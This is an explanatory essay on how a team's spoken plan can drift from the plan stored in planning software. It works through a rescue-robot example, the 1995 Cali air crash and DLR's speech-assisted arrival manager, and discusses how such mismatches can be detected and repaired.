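# When a team's plan and an AI planner's plan differ: causes, detection and repair

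## Two plans for one task: what the team knows and what the software stores

Planning software takes a description of a situation and a goal, and computes a sequence of actions to get from the situation to the goal. Pilots, air traffic controllers, military crews and rescue teams work with such programs. Office and research teams now also give written plans to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A team that works this way has two plans. The team's plan is what its members believe they have agreed about who does what, in which order, by when and why. The system plan is the one stored in the software, which the software either executes or uses to give advice.

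The team's plan and the software's plan differ when people change the plan by talking and nobody updates the software, or when someone enters something other than what the team meant. A plan mismatch is a difference between the two that would change what somebody does. Mismatches are difficult partly because the plans are different kinds of thing, one known by people and the other stored in software.

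### The plan in the file

Many research planners take problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998 and which became the field's common notation. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes the version that added time and quantities for a 2002 planning competition. A PDDL problem has two parts. The domain description lists the possible kinds of action, with the conditions each requires and the effects it has. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle can drive between two cities if it is in the first, a road leads to the second and it has fuel. Afterwards it is in the second city with one level less fuel. The problem description lists the objects (a truck, a car and four cities), the facts at the start and the goal (the truck in Paris and the car in Rome).

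The list of starting facts has to be exhaustive. For example, a line for the road from Paris to Berlin lets the car drive only in that direction, so somebody has to write a second line for the road back.

Here are two actions for a rescue robot and a medic in the same notation:

```
(:durative-action inspect
  :parameters (?r - robot ?x - room)
  :duration (= ?duration 10)
  :condition (and (at start (in ?r ?x))
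                  (over all (in ?r ?x)))
  :effect (at end (inspected ?x)))

(:action enter
  :parameters (?m - medic ?x - room)
  :precondition (inspected ?x)
  :effect (in ?m ?x))
```

The robot takes 10 minutes to inspect a room. It must be in the room throughout the inspection, and the room counts as inspected only at the end. A medic may enter a room only once it counts as inspected. (A condition must already hold before an action can rely on it, so the earliest valid entry is just after minute 10, but this difference does not matter below.) Given a goal such as "the medic has been in both rooms", and perhaps an instruction to minimise total time, the planner searches for a timed list of actions that breaks none of the conditions.

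These files have no separate place for reasons. Fox and Long follow McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", which means the language should describe how the world works and leave out hints on how to search for a plan. "B first, because we heard somebody in there" is neither a condition nor an effect. Someone has to turn it into a deadline, a starting fact or a goal before it can change the output, and the reason tends to be lost when they do.

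Software for human-robot teams also records who can do what. *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that lets a robot carry out a plan with a person. Its input lists the activities, the order constraints among them, the deadlines and, for each team member, the activities that member can perform and how long each one takes. Timing rules are written as intervals. For an activity that begins at Xᵢ and ends at Xₖ, the rule has the form Xₖ − Xᵢ ∈ [a, b]. In their experiment, where one person and one robot assembled structures from building blocks, fetching a bag of blocks took the person 15 to 30 seconds and the robot 65 to 120 seconds. Shah and colleagues wanted this input to serve the same purpose as the shared mental model in a human team.

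### The plan in people's heads

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a task or system works. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, use an older definition by Rouse and Morris, in which people rely on such models to describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict its future states. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, extended the idea to teams. In Lim and Klein's summary, they proposed that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four models: of the equipment, of the task, of how the members interact, and of one another's knowledge, skills and weaknesses. If a medic works with an inspection robot, the four models might include, in the same order, that the robot needs 10 minutes per room, that nobody enters a room until the robot has finished,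 that the team leader gives the word to go in, and that the medic hates waiting.

Later researchers usually group the four into two parts, task (equipment and procedures) and team (interaction and people). Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, measured the two parts separately in 56 pairs of students on a flight-combat simulator. They found that greater similarity between partners in either part was associated with better teamwork.

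"Shared" is a slightly misleading word here, because the models need to be compatible but not identical. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that teams depend on their members knowing different things and understanding those differences well enough to coordinate. The medic doesn't need to know how the robot maps a room, and the robot's operator doesn't need to know triage, but they must agree on when room B is safe. Lim and Klein stress that teammates can also agree perfectly and be wrong together. If the team and the software both put room B first and its floor has collapsed, their plans match but could still lead to an accident.

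Much of a team's plan goes unspoken. Shah and colleagues, reviewing studies of military, aviation and medical teams, report that the best teams typically do not settle beforehand who will do what and when; they redistribute the work as events unfold. "B first" may imply a reason (a voice from behind the door), a fallback (if the door jams, go to A) and an assumption about who is watching the corridor, and there may be no single member who knows all of it. Chaski had some of this flexibility because it put off its choices until just before each action. But it could not replan when somebody changed their mind halfway through an activity, so the experiment required anyone who had announced an activity to finish it. That rule is much harder to follow in a burning building than in an experiment with building blocks.

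Lindley and colleagues are more doubtful than Shah and colleagues that a file can replace shared understanding. They distinguish human mental models from machine representations, and argue that a representation becomes useful for coordination only when people interpret it in their present circumstances. The two positions are partly compatible, since Chaski's file worked in a setting with fixed tasks, known abilities and a spoken update at the start and end of each activity. That result doesn't establish whether a file can serve the same purpose over weeks of changing work.

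People bring their models into line largely by talking. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of this process, called grounding, by which speakers establish that the listener has understood something well enough for the purpose at hand. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a fitting reply or the same words repeated. People look for this positive evidence and don't usually treat the absence of a complaint as enough.

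When exact wording matters, people repeat it. In the British calls to directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the telephone number over 70% of the time. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, one speaker repeats a house number as forty-one and the other corrects it to forty-nine. Pilots and controllers have turned this habit into a procedure called the readback, in which the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can catch errors.

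### Two rooms and a medic

Suppose a robot needs 10 minutes to inspect each room and must finish before the medic enters it. Travel between rooms takes no time. The system plan is room A, then room B. Just before the start, the leader says "let's take B first", the medic answers "B first, right", and the operator nods. Nobody enters the change in the software. The medic cannot see the robot and uses her watch to decide when to enter.

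| Minute | Team's plan | System plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Robot inspects B | Robot inspects A |
| 10 | Medic enters B | Medic enters A |
| 10–20 | Robot inspects A | Robot inspects B |
| 20 | Medic enters A | Medic enters B |

The robot follows the right-hand column, and the medic follows the middle one. At minute 10 she enters B, which the robot will not finish inspecting until minute 20.

The conversation met Clark and Brennan's standard. The leader presented the change, the others accepted it, and each of them could reasonably believe that everyone had understood. But nobody presented it to the planner. Although Clark and Brennan were writing about conversation between people, two of their observations apply fairly well here. People use as little joint effort as the medium allows to establish that they understand each other, and typing takes more effort than speaking. Entering the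 change is extra work after the team members already understand one another, so it is easy to skip. Text also stays available for review after speech has faded, so anyone who checks the order at minute 5 will find A on the screen, with no sign that the team has dropped it.

The medic can end up in an uninspected room by other routes, and they call for different checks.

The operator may enter the change incorrectly. For example, if the building has a room B on each of two floors, he may select the upper one when the team means the lower. This is arguably worse than not entering the change, because the stored plan looks up to date and a supervisor who asks whether it has been updated will be told "yes". Reading the stored plan aloud, including the floor, to the person who ordered the change would expose the error.

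Two plans can also have the same order but rest on different facts. Both put B first, but the medic worked with a faster robot last week and expects each room to take 6 minutes, while the file lists 10. She therefore enters B at minute 6. Comparing the sequences won't reveal this difference, so someone has to compare the durations. Planners are vulnerable to this problem because goal-based programs typically assume that the model they receive is complete, as Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues note in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017).

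Sometimes the team members disagree with each other. If the operator was on the radio while the others talked, he still thinks A comes first, and the software still lists A first. The team then has no single plan to compare with the system's. Checking the screen makes this worse, because it shows the operator the order he already believes is right. Careful typing doesn't help until the operator and the medic find out that they disagree.

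A stored plan can also go out of date without anyone making a decision. The operator correctly enters B as the first location, but at minute 3 the casualty in B walks out unaided. Everyone who sees him turns to A, and nobody mentions the change because it seems obvious. The robot stays in B until minute 10. The medic assumes that it moved to A at minute 3, so she enters A at minute 13, seven minutes before the robot finishes there. Lindley and colleagues describe this pattern in longer-running work, where goals, plans and roles remain in files while their significance changes. Their evidence is two qualitative team studies and their own experience with a shared repository, which they call illustrative. Nobody has yet tested their framework prospectively.

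### Which differences matter, and by when

Most differences between the two plans do no harm. If the file has the robot entering B by the left-hand door and the medic pictures the right-hand one, nobody acts differently. Chakraborti and colleagues write that teammates need not synchronise every piece of information, and that constantly asking people for it can add significantly to their mental load. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, use a similar definition of shared situation awareness, which covers only the information that teammates need for their goals.

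Finding that part in advance is harder than the definition suggests, because the same discrepancy can be harmless or dangerous depending on how people work. Suppose the medic expects an inspection to take 9 minutes and the file has 10. If she waits for the robot's signal, she only waits a minute longer than she expected. If she goes by her watch, she enters the room with a minute of inspection left. The size of a difference is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A better test is whether the difference affects what triggers each person's next action.

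A mismatch does harm if somebody finishes repairing it after the first action that depends on it. If somebody notices the mismatch at minute n, the repair takes r minutes and the action happens at minute d, the repair comes too late when n + r > d.

Two actions in the original example depend on the order of the rooms. The robot leaves for A at minute 0, so the mismatch starts delaying the inspection of B immediately. If the operator redirects the robot at minute 3, it finishes B at minute 13, and the lost time can't be recovered. The medic enters B at minute 10, but a shouted "wait" is enough to stop her. The team can therefore still protect her until almost minute 10, long after it is too late to keep the schedule.

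If she depends on the software for a new schedule, she has less time to spare. Shah and colleagues report that replanning in earlier systems could take tens to hundreds of seconds. If replanning takes 200 seconds, somebody has to notice the mismatch by 6 minutes 40 seconds. Chaski chose its next step within a quarter of a second on 89% of moderately sized test plans, against 24% for an older program, though only for changes that its stored plan already allowed for. Such speed reduces r but not n, and the software cannot replan for a change that nobody has entered.

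## Cali, 1995: a spoken route change under time pressure

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain ridge northeast of Cali, Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. The aircraft had no fault and the weather was clear. In the last seven minutes of the flight, the two pilots had changed their landing plan by talking with each other and an air traffic controller, and the route in the aircraft's computer no longer matched the one they meant to fly.

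The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, is the fullest account. Its investigators had the cockpit voice recording, the flight data and a memory card from the wreckage that still held the stored route, so readers can compare the crew's plan with that route, mostly to the second.

The flight management computer stores a route as a list of named points, draws it on a map display for the pilots and can steer the aircraft along it. The map on this aircraft showed no mountains. Unlike an AI planner, the computer does not choose goals, weigh alternatives or work out what the pilots want. The case shows how errors can arise when people enter a spoken change into a stored plan, and more advanced software that depends on what people enter has the same problem. The case is not evidence of how people behave when software proposes a plan of its own.

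### From the clearance to the crash

Cali's airport lies in a long valley that runs north to south between mountains of up to 14,000 feet. The crew was coming from the north and expected to fly past the airport and land from the south on runway 01, as almost all of the airline's flights did. One of them had entered that approach in the computer. They had taken off about two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time because the delay was cutting into the cabin crew's rest. The first officer, who had never been to Cali, was flying, while the captain, who had been there 13 times, handled the radio.

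At 2134:59 the controller, who had no radar, cleared (authorised) them to fly to the Cali radio beacon, south of the airport, and told them to report passing Tulua, a beacon about 33 miles north of the airport. He meant them to fly to Cali by way of Tulua. The captain read this back as "cleared direct to Cali", added that he would report Tulua, and asked if that was correct. The controller said "affirmative". At 2135:28, one second after thanking the controller, the captain told the first officer that he had put "direct Cali" into the computer. This entry made the software delete every point between the aircraft and Cali, including Tulua.

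At 2136:31 the controller offered the crew runway 19, the same strip approached from the north. The captain asked the first officer whether he would like it. The first officer said yes, though they would have to "scramble to get down". The exchange took four seconds. Aeronautica Civil lists eight tasks that the change created, including finding and studying a different chart, entering the new approach, comparing the chart with the computer and descending over a much shorter distance.

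The new clearance included a standard route called the Rozo One arrival, which starts at Tulua but is named after the Rozo beacon, 2.6 miles from the runway. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) says that international guidance recommends naming an arrival after the point where it begins, and that the crew may have assumed this one was. At 2137:29 the captain asked to go direct to Rozo "and then do the Rozo arrival". Taken literally, he was asking to fly almost to the runway, then turn round and go back to the start of the arrival. The controller answered "affirmative" and repeated the name of the arrival. He later told investigators that the request had made little sense to him and that his English was not good enough to say so.

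One of the pilots (the investigators could not establish which) then entered the letter R, because the approach chart marks Rozo with an R. The Colombian government had also assigned R to Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá that used the same radio frequency. The computer's database could not hold two entries under one identifier, so the company that compiled it had listed Romeo under R, because Bogotá is the larger city, and Rozo under its full name. Typing R therefore brought up a list of 12 beacons from several countries, nearest first, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing. The pilot chose the first entry, which would normally have been sensible.

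The coordinates that the investigators recovered show how much that letter changed the aircraft's route. Rozo is about 31 miles from Tulua, a little west of south, straight down the valley. Romeo is about 132 miles from Tulua, to the east-northeast, across the mountains. The aircraft was heading 193 degrees, so the correct entry would hardly have turned it.

The aircraft began turning left at 2137:43, as it passed Tulua in a descent from 18,000 feet. The turn lasted 98 seconds, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's timings. At 2138:49 the first officer asked where they were, and nine seconds later he asked where they were heading. The captain replied that he didn't know. American's investigators found that the mistake had gone unnoticed for 66 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Blames Code in Computer for Colombia Crash*. If they counted from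 the start of the turn, the 66 seconds ended exactly when the first officer asked where they were.

Both pilots now knew that something was wrong, but the captain kept searching the computer for Tulua, which was behind them. At 2139:21 the first officer started turning right, and at 2140:56 they decided to fly directly to Rozo. By then a ridge lay across the direct route. The ground warning sounded at 2141:15. The first officer applied full power and pulled up, but the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft lose height, were still out. The aircraft hit trees near the top of the ridge at about 8,900 feet, and the recording ended at 2141:28. The American investigators calculated that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second into the climb, the aircraft would have been 150 feet higher at the point of impact and might have cleared the ridge.

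### Which check, and how many seconds

The table compares the crew's plan with the stored route. The last column gives rough estimates of how long each check would take someone with the display in view, because the investigators did not time the checks.

| Time | Crew's plan | Route in the computer | Check that would show the difference | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2135:28 | Report Tulua, continue to Cali | Straight to Cali, without Tulua | Read the next point on the screen against the clearance | 5 seconds |
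| 2136:42 | Land on runway 19 | Approach to runway 01 | Read the stored runway aloud | 5 seconds |
| 2137:43 | Fly to Rozo | Fly to Romeo | See where the new line points before confirming it | 1–2 seconds |
| 2140:56 to the crash | Fly to Rozo, land on runway 19 | Tulua, Romeo, Cali, then runway 01 | Read the whole list of points aloud | 10 seconds |

The bottom row shows the route stored on the memory card at impact. Nearly five minutes after the crew accepted runway 19, the computer still contained the approach to runway 01 because nobody had entered the change.

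The check in the third row was the decisive one. When investigators typed R in a Boeing simulator, a white dashed line appeared on the map and ran off the edge to the east-northeast. Once they confirmed the entry, the line became solid magenta and the simulated aircraft turned to follow it. A pilot could also have compared Romeo's latitude and longitude with Rozo's. The National Transportation Safety Board considers comparing coordinates slow and hard under a high workload, and checking the line on the map easier and less prone to error.

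American Airlines already required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before confirming any change of course through the computer. The pilot who confirmed R did neither. The check takes a second or two and would very probably have worked. Aeronautica Civil blames the omission mainly on the time pressure the crew had put themselves under. Even a check this short needs someone with attention to spare at the right moment, and both pilots were busy with the tasks that the new runway had brought.

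The first difference was on the display for 135 seconds, from the captain's entry until the aircraft passed Tulua. To spot it, the pilots had to notice that Tulua was missing, and people are poor at noticing that a name has dropped off a list. For this reason, some software repairs look more dependable than another rule. Boeing had already developed a change that kept points like Tulua on the map after a "direct to" command, but this aircraft did not have it. With that change, Tulua would have stayed in view and then moved behind the aircraft symbol, with no extra work for either pilot. American investigators asked the US regulator to make the change compulsory.

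The deadline for repair also depended on which repair the crew chose. They noticed trouble at 2138:49, 146 seconds before the ground warning, and spent that time working out where they were and rebuilding the route. Stopping the descent would have been quicker. More than a minute after the first officer's question, the captain gave their height as 10,000 feet, and the ridge they hit is about 9,000 feet high. Levelling off at any point up to then would probably have carried them over it. In terms of the rule in the previous section, r was a few seconds for stopping the descent but, as it turned out, longer than they had for sorting out the route. Correcting the route without stopping the descent took them into the ridge, because the correction assumed that the way to Rozo was still as clear as it had been at Tulua.

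The parties disagreed about how much the letter R contributed to the crash. American emphasised the code in the computer. Aeronautica Civil lists the naming difference only as a contributing factor. It gives as probable causes the crew's poor preparation for runway 19, their failure to abandon the approach, their loss of awareness of where they and the terrain were, and their failure to go back to basic radio navigation once the computer had become confusing. I think the record supports Aeronautica Civil's ordering, because the crew had doubts within about a minute of the wrong entry. But the naming difference explains how two competent pilots could agree on Rozo and still send the aircraft towards Bogotá.

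### Briefing, speaking intentions aloud and readback

Pilots have three spoken methods for keeping their plans together, and flight 965 tests each of them.

In a briefing, held before the busy phase, the crew go through what they are about to do and what might change. The voice recording covers the last half hour and contains no briefing. Aeronautica Civil could not rule out an earlier one, but David Simmon, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned* (1998), concludes from the confusion that followed that no adequate briefing took place. (CFIT, or controlled flight into terrain, is a crash in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.) He thinks it should have covered both runways, with planned heights and speeds over Cali for one and over Tulua for the other. Many pilots say they spend 10 to 20 minutes reviewing the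 approach to a difficult airport. The recording includes almost 14 minutes of level flight before the descent, so the crew probably had time.

The airline required a less thorough briefing than Simmon calls for. In good weather the captain had to cover only who would fly, the type of approach and the runway. A fuller briefing was required only in low cloud or poor visibility. A crew who had talked through the approach to runway 19 would have known that the arrival began at Tulua and that Rozo was next to the runway. They could also have loaded the stored approach instead of improvising by entering a single letter. Aeronautica Civil thinks this crew would likely have selected the stored approach if they'd had more time.

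Saying what you intend to do gives the other person a chance to object only if you say it before acting. The captain announced "direct Cali" after he had already entered it, and nobody seems to have announced the entry of R.

Readback worked better in this accident than its reputation suggests, but it missed the error that mattered. About half an hour before the crash, a controller in Bogotá gave the crew the transponder code 2314 (a number that identifies an aircraft to radar), and the captain read back 2214. The controller resolved the difference by changing the assigned code to match. Later the captain promised to report "the VOR", a type of beacon, and the Cali controller specified Tulua. But when the captain inserted "direct" into his clearance, the controller confirmed it. Simmon counts 27 errors in the accident and leaves out five more radio or readback errors as too minor to have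 contributed. One flight can't establish how often readback misses errors, but this one shows that small slips were common even between professionals and that a "yes" from the other end was weak evidence of agreement.

A correct readback can be useless too. At 2137:46 the controller asked the crew to report Tulua, and the captain repeated the instruction accurately, but they had passed Tulua three seconds earlier. Readback checks whether two people's words match, not where the aircraft is or what its computer contains. The captain made his computer entry at 2135:28, after an earlier readback, so that readback could not have checked it. Sending clearances as text, as controllers over the North Atlantic now do, reduces mishearing, but reading the route back *from the screen* would address this gap more directly.

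### What experiments on crews add

An accident is a single case, and investigators judge what the crew should have said after learning how it ended. Experiments can compare crews who faced the same problem.

Orasanu and Fischer (1992), in *Team Cognition in the Cockpit*, used videotapes of 18 two-person and 24 three-person airline crews in NASA simulators. Bad weather forced each crew to break off a landing, and a hydraulic system failed as they climbed away. They then had to choose another airport, knowing that they would have to lower the wheels and flaps by hand. The researchers selected the five best-performing and five worst-performing crews of each size, judged mainly by procedural and handling errors. Assistants who did not know which crews had performed well sorted the pilots' remarks into goals, plans, predictions, explanations, task assignments and commands.

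Good captains stated more plans and strategies than poor captains, though the two groups did not differ in how much they talked about the task. First officers showed the reverse pattern, making 0.40 plan statements a minute in the poor crews and 0.31 in the good ones. Orasanu and Fischer suggest that first officers in the poor crews were trying to make up for captains who did not plan. Something similar may have happened at Cali, where the first officer responded to the captain's "let's press on" by asking "press on to where though?"

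The comparison uses 20 crews picked from the extremes, which tends to exaggerate differences, and Orasanu and Fischer say their analysis cannot establish how the differences in performance arose. Captains who plan aloud may perform better just because they are better pilots.

In an experiment with simulated missions, Stout and colleagues (1999, *Planning, Shared Mental Models, and Coordinated Performance*) found that teams that planned better beforehand had more similar mental models, communicated more efficiently under high workload and coordinated better. In Mathieu and colleagues' flight-combat study, teams with more similar models also had better mission results, but similarity had no separate link with results once the researchers accounted for teamwork. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*) pooled 65 studies and did find a separate link,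 although they counted a wider range of shared knowledge, including knowing who knows what. Shared understanding and performance went together across this research, but it is still unclear how much of the effect passes through visible teamwork.

These studies support the part of the explanation that concerns preparation, but they do little to explain the error with the letter R. They compare one person's understanding with another's, and the two pilots at Cali may well have had the same idea of what R meant. A measure of similarity would have rated that as agreement. Good planning would have helped indirectly, by making a hurried entry less likely.

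### Good crews that say less

One objection to asking crews to talk more is that good teams often talk less under pressure, and Orasanu and Fischer's findings give this some support. In two-person crews, the good captains issued fewer commands after the hydraulic failure than before it, while the poor captains issued more. Orasanu and Fischer say the good captains talked less overall, but their statistics show no significant change in the rate of talk. In three-person crews the pattern reversed, and good captains almost doubled their talk about the task.

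The quieter captains had used the calm part of the flight to plan for events such as a missed landing. After the failure, they stated their goals and priorities and handed the troubleshooting to the first officer. Stout and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Saying little is efficient when everyone already knows the plan, but a crew that skipped the planning can't get the same benefit by being quiet. The earlier plan also has to cover what actually happens. Even if the Cali crew had briefed runway 01 thoroughly, they would still have had plenty to discuss after the route change.

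Silence is also a problem for software that is supposed to follow the plan by listening, as some newer air traffic programs do with the radio. Two pilots who understand each other can agree on a change with a nod, which a microphone can't pick up.

In *Can Dialogue Features Help Predict Team Performance?*, Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can predict a team's performance from what its members say. They used recordings from a US Navy exercise in which 16 teams of six officers defended a simulated ship and spoke over an intercom. Experts had scored each team from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects of teamwork, such as brevity, error correction and stating priorities. The researchers counted features of the transcripts, including the number of turns, words per turn and how often people gave commands or asked for information. They then trained statistical models on 15 dialogues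 at a time and predicted the remaining team's scores.

On every aspect, the best model beat a baseline that always guessed 3. Its typical error in scoring brevity was 0.46 points, against 0.71 for the baseline, and its error in scoring stating priorities was 0.92, against 1.00. But that baseline is easy to beat when a team's average score is well above 3. A fairer comparison is with always guessing the average, which gives an error close to the spread of the scores. For proper phraseology, the best model's error was 0.45 and the spread was 0.48, so using the transcripts barely improved on guessing the average. For error correction, the aspect closest to catching a plan mismatch, the spread was 0.86. One model had an error of 0.47, and the other five had errors between 0.80 and 0.90. One good result out of six on 16 dialogues could easily be luck. Georgila and colleagues say they need more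 data, and all 16 dialogues came from a single scenario.

They also tried marking where each command, suggestion or request began and where somebody resolved it, which is closer to what a plan-following program would need. Three people who marked the same dialogue agreed fairly well on beginnings (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on resolutions (0.66). If trained annotators with a transcript can't always tell whether a team has settled something, software processing live speech will have difficulty too.

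The captain said "Rozo" over the radio at 2137:29, and within seconds the aircraft's computer had a beacon in Bogotá as its next destination. No system on board compared what the captain said with the data in the computer. Such a comparison might have identified the error, which a score for teamwork would not have done.

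## An arrival planner that could not hear the controller

Aircraft reach a busy airport from several directions but have to land one at a time. An approach controller merges them into a single line by telling pilots when to slow down, descend and turn. An arrival manager is a program that plans this line. Airports such as Frankfurt and Paris have had one since the early 1990s, mainly to coordinate traffic between control positions. *Increased Acceptance of Controller Assistance by Automatic Speech Recognition* (Helmke, Ehr and colleagues, 2013) describes 4D-CARMA, a more ambitious research version from the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

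4D-CARMA gives each approaching aircraft a place in the landing sequence and sets target times for it to reach points along its route, such as the start of the runway. It then calculates a trajectory (a path with heights and speeds) that meets those times and turns it into instructions the controller could give, such as a new speed or heading. In the trials, it repeated these steps every five seconds with new radar data. Unlike the computer on flight 965, it chose the order of the aircraft itself, but the controller remained responsible and could ignore its advice.

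The controller and the pilots in one sector share a radio frequency. They all hear every instruction and readback, so they can keep track of what is about to happen. The arrival manager has no access to this frequency and receives only radar positions and anything the controller takes the time to type.

In one of Helmke and colleagues' examples, flights BMA419 and DLH123 are converging, and 4D-CARMA plans to land BMA419 first. The controller prefers the opposite order and tells BMA419 to slow down. Once the pilot reads the instruction back, the team's plan has changed, but the system plan still has BMA419 in front, and the software's next suggestions will follow that order.

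### Late on the old plan, or following a new one?

4D-CARMA classes an aircraft as off the plan if it is more than half a nautical mile to either side of its planned trajectory, more than 500 feet above or below it, or more than 10 seconds early or late.

A change of speed takes a while to cross these limits. If BMA419 slowed instantly from 220 knots to 180 while the plan still assumed 220, it would fall about 0.18 seconds further behind the plan every second, and would take 55 seconds to fall 10 seconds behind. A real aircraft would take longer, because the pilot has to respond and the speed drops gradually. The software recognises turns sooner. Helmke and colleagues estimate that it may need up to 25 seconds, including the readback, the pilot's reaction and the interval between radar updates.

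The software then has to interpret what it has detected, and the radar data can look the same in two different situations. If BMA419 is late because of a headwind and the controller still intends it to land first, the software should keep the order and suggest a correction. But if she has given first place to DLH123, that correction would work against her.

Replanning at every small deviation would make the advice unstable. A gust could move an aircraft from eleventh to twelfth place and back within a minute, and the sequence would change after a controller had started to act on it. But if the software waits for stronger evidence, it keeps giving advice for a sequence that the controller has already abandoned. Lowering the limit from 10 seconds to 5 would halve the delay in the example above, but it would also flag every aircraft that the wind had slowed by 5 seconds. Even after the software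 detects a deviation, it can't calculate a useful trajectory until it has the new heading, because an aircraft that has begun to turn left might be turning by 20 degrees or by 90.

This problem arises because people issue the instructions by voice. *Towards Full ATC Automation for Aircraft Ground movement*, by Nöhren, Schaper and Tyburzy, describes a DLR prototype that both plans taxi routes and sends the commands to the aircraft. If an aircraft strays from its route by a set margin, the software recalculates. While the automatic mode is on, the software normally gives the orders, so it rarely has to check whether a controller ordered the change.

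An arrival manager's advice tends to be worst when the controller is busiest. Controllers depart from the software's plan mostly in complicated traffic, when they also have no time to type in what they have done. Helmke and colleagues blame unreliable advice for arrival managers' failure to progress from coordinating traffic to suggesting instructions.

### Adding the radio to the radar

To fix this, they added a speech recogniser that picks up the controller's instructions. Another program extracts the call sign, command type and value, and 4D-CARMA plans with these as if someone had typed them in. The controller does no extra work. The software also receives the target speed or heading before the aircraft begins to respond, so it doesn't have to estimate where the manoeuvre will end.

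Helmke and colleagues report that, with radar alone, the software often needed at least 40 seconds to recognise that a controller had departed from its plan. Speech recognition cut this delay to about 5 seconds, which is one planning cycle. *Assistant based speech recognition* (Gürlük, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2015) gives the delay with radar alone as 30 seconds or more. These are typical figures rather than averages over many timed deviations. The 2013 trials measured how much of the time aircraft were off the planned trajectory and how early the planned landing order became final, rather than the delay itself.

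The trials ran in shadow mode, with 4D-CARMA planning alongside the controller without showing its advice. The first set used about half an hour of recorded radar data from Frankfurt and the same from Cologne/Bonn. There were no voice recordings, so the researchers simulated a perfect speech recogniser by giving the software a matching command wherever the radar showed a significant change of height, direction or speed. At Frankfurt, the commands reduced the share of time that aircraft were off the plan from 33% to 14%. For groups of six successive aircraft, the software settled on the correct order 912 seconds before the last one landed, compared with 676 seconds without the commands. These results show how much a planner could gain from perfect recognition, but the trials did not test how much recognition errors would reduce that gain. Traffic at Cologne/Bonn was lighter and the order more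 stable, so the commands helped in only a few cases, such as when a controller switched from the usual runway to another.

The second set used real speech. A controller from Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic service, handled simulated Frankfurt arrivals in December 2012. The controller could give only three kinds of instruction (slow down, descend, and turn towards the final approach), one at a time and in standard wording. The recogniser got 96.4% of them right. When 4D-CARMA received the commands, aircraft were off the plan 3% of the time, compared with 18% when it didn't. The landing order hardly became more stable, because the controller departed from the planned order only once. That time, speech recognition brought the update forward by 15 seconds, less than half of the 35 seconds implied by the headline figures.

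The 3% is probably too favourable, because the recogniser's output also steered the simulated aircraft. If the controller said 240 knots and the software recognised 250, the aircraft flew at 250, as 4D-CARMA predicted. An automatic consistency check removed the other recognition errors but missed this one. The controller's plan and the system plan then differed, but the measure counted them as matching.

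### What the planner can do for the recogniser

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate:

word error rate = (words inserted + words missed + words replaced) / words spoken

A recogniser normally produces a network of possible sentences, each with a score, and picks the sentence with the best score. Helmke and colleagues changed the scores using information from 4D-CARMA. They penalised a sentence if its call sign matched no aircraft in the sector, or if it told an aircraft to descend to a height it was already below.

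They tested this on 1,107 commands read aloud by 16 people. Without help, the word error rate was 2.81%, but because the average command had 9.5 words, 22.58% of the commands contained at least one error. A single wrong digit can change a command's meaning. With the list of call signs, the word error rate fell to 0.55% and the share of commands with an error to 4.61%. The list works well because it narrows more than 200,000 valid call signs to those of the few aircraft on the frequency. Adding the aircraft's speeds and heights barely improved the results (0.52% and 4.52%).

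Most of the benefit came from the list of call signs, which fortunately doesn't depend on what the software has planned. A recogniser that favoured the instructions in the system plan could replace an unexpected command with the expected one and hide the deviation that the planner needs to find. Later systems also predict likely commands, so their designers have to make sure the systems can still recognise unlikely ones.

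The test was much easier than real use. The 16 readers, none of them controllers, read simple commands from a screen into a headset. 4D-CARMA had generated those commands, so the readers could not depart from its plan. Working controllers shorten call signs and combine instructions. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), five controllers labelled 500 transmissions, and 37.6% of these contained more than one action. Helmke and colleagues had left such combinations out of their test and warned that including them would raise the error rate significantly.

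Recording quality also greatly affects accuracy. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a simulator for training controllers, cites 2024 results for a version of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser adapted to air traffic control. The adapted version's word error rate was 1.19% on ATCOSIM, which contains clean recordings from simulations, and 16.74% on ATCO2, which contains real radio traffic.

### Trials with working controllers

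Word errors are only a rough guide to what a planner receives. A missed "good morning" does no harm, while a wrong digit in a height makes the whole command useless. Later DLR trials therefore counted commands, and accepted one as recognised only if every part was right, including any condition such as "after passing" a certain point. Ohneiser (2026), in *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions*, collects the results, including these from approach control:

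| Project | Whose speech | Commands recognised | Commands recognised wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcListant, Düsseldorf | About a dozen controllers in a simulator | Over 95% | Under 2% |
| MALORCA, Prague and Vienna | 5 controllers in simulations, 12 at work | 96.5% | 0.6% (Prague), 3.2% (Vienna) |
| PROSA, Vienna | 12 controllers in a simulator | 92.5% | 2.4% |

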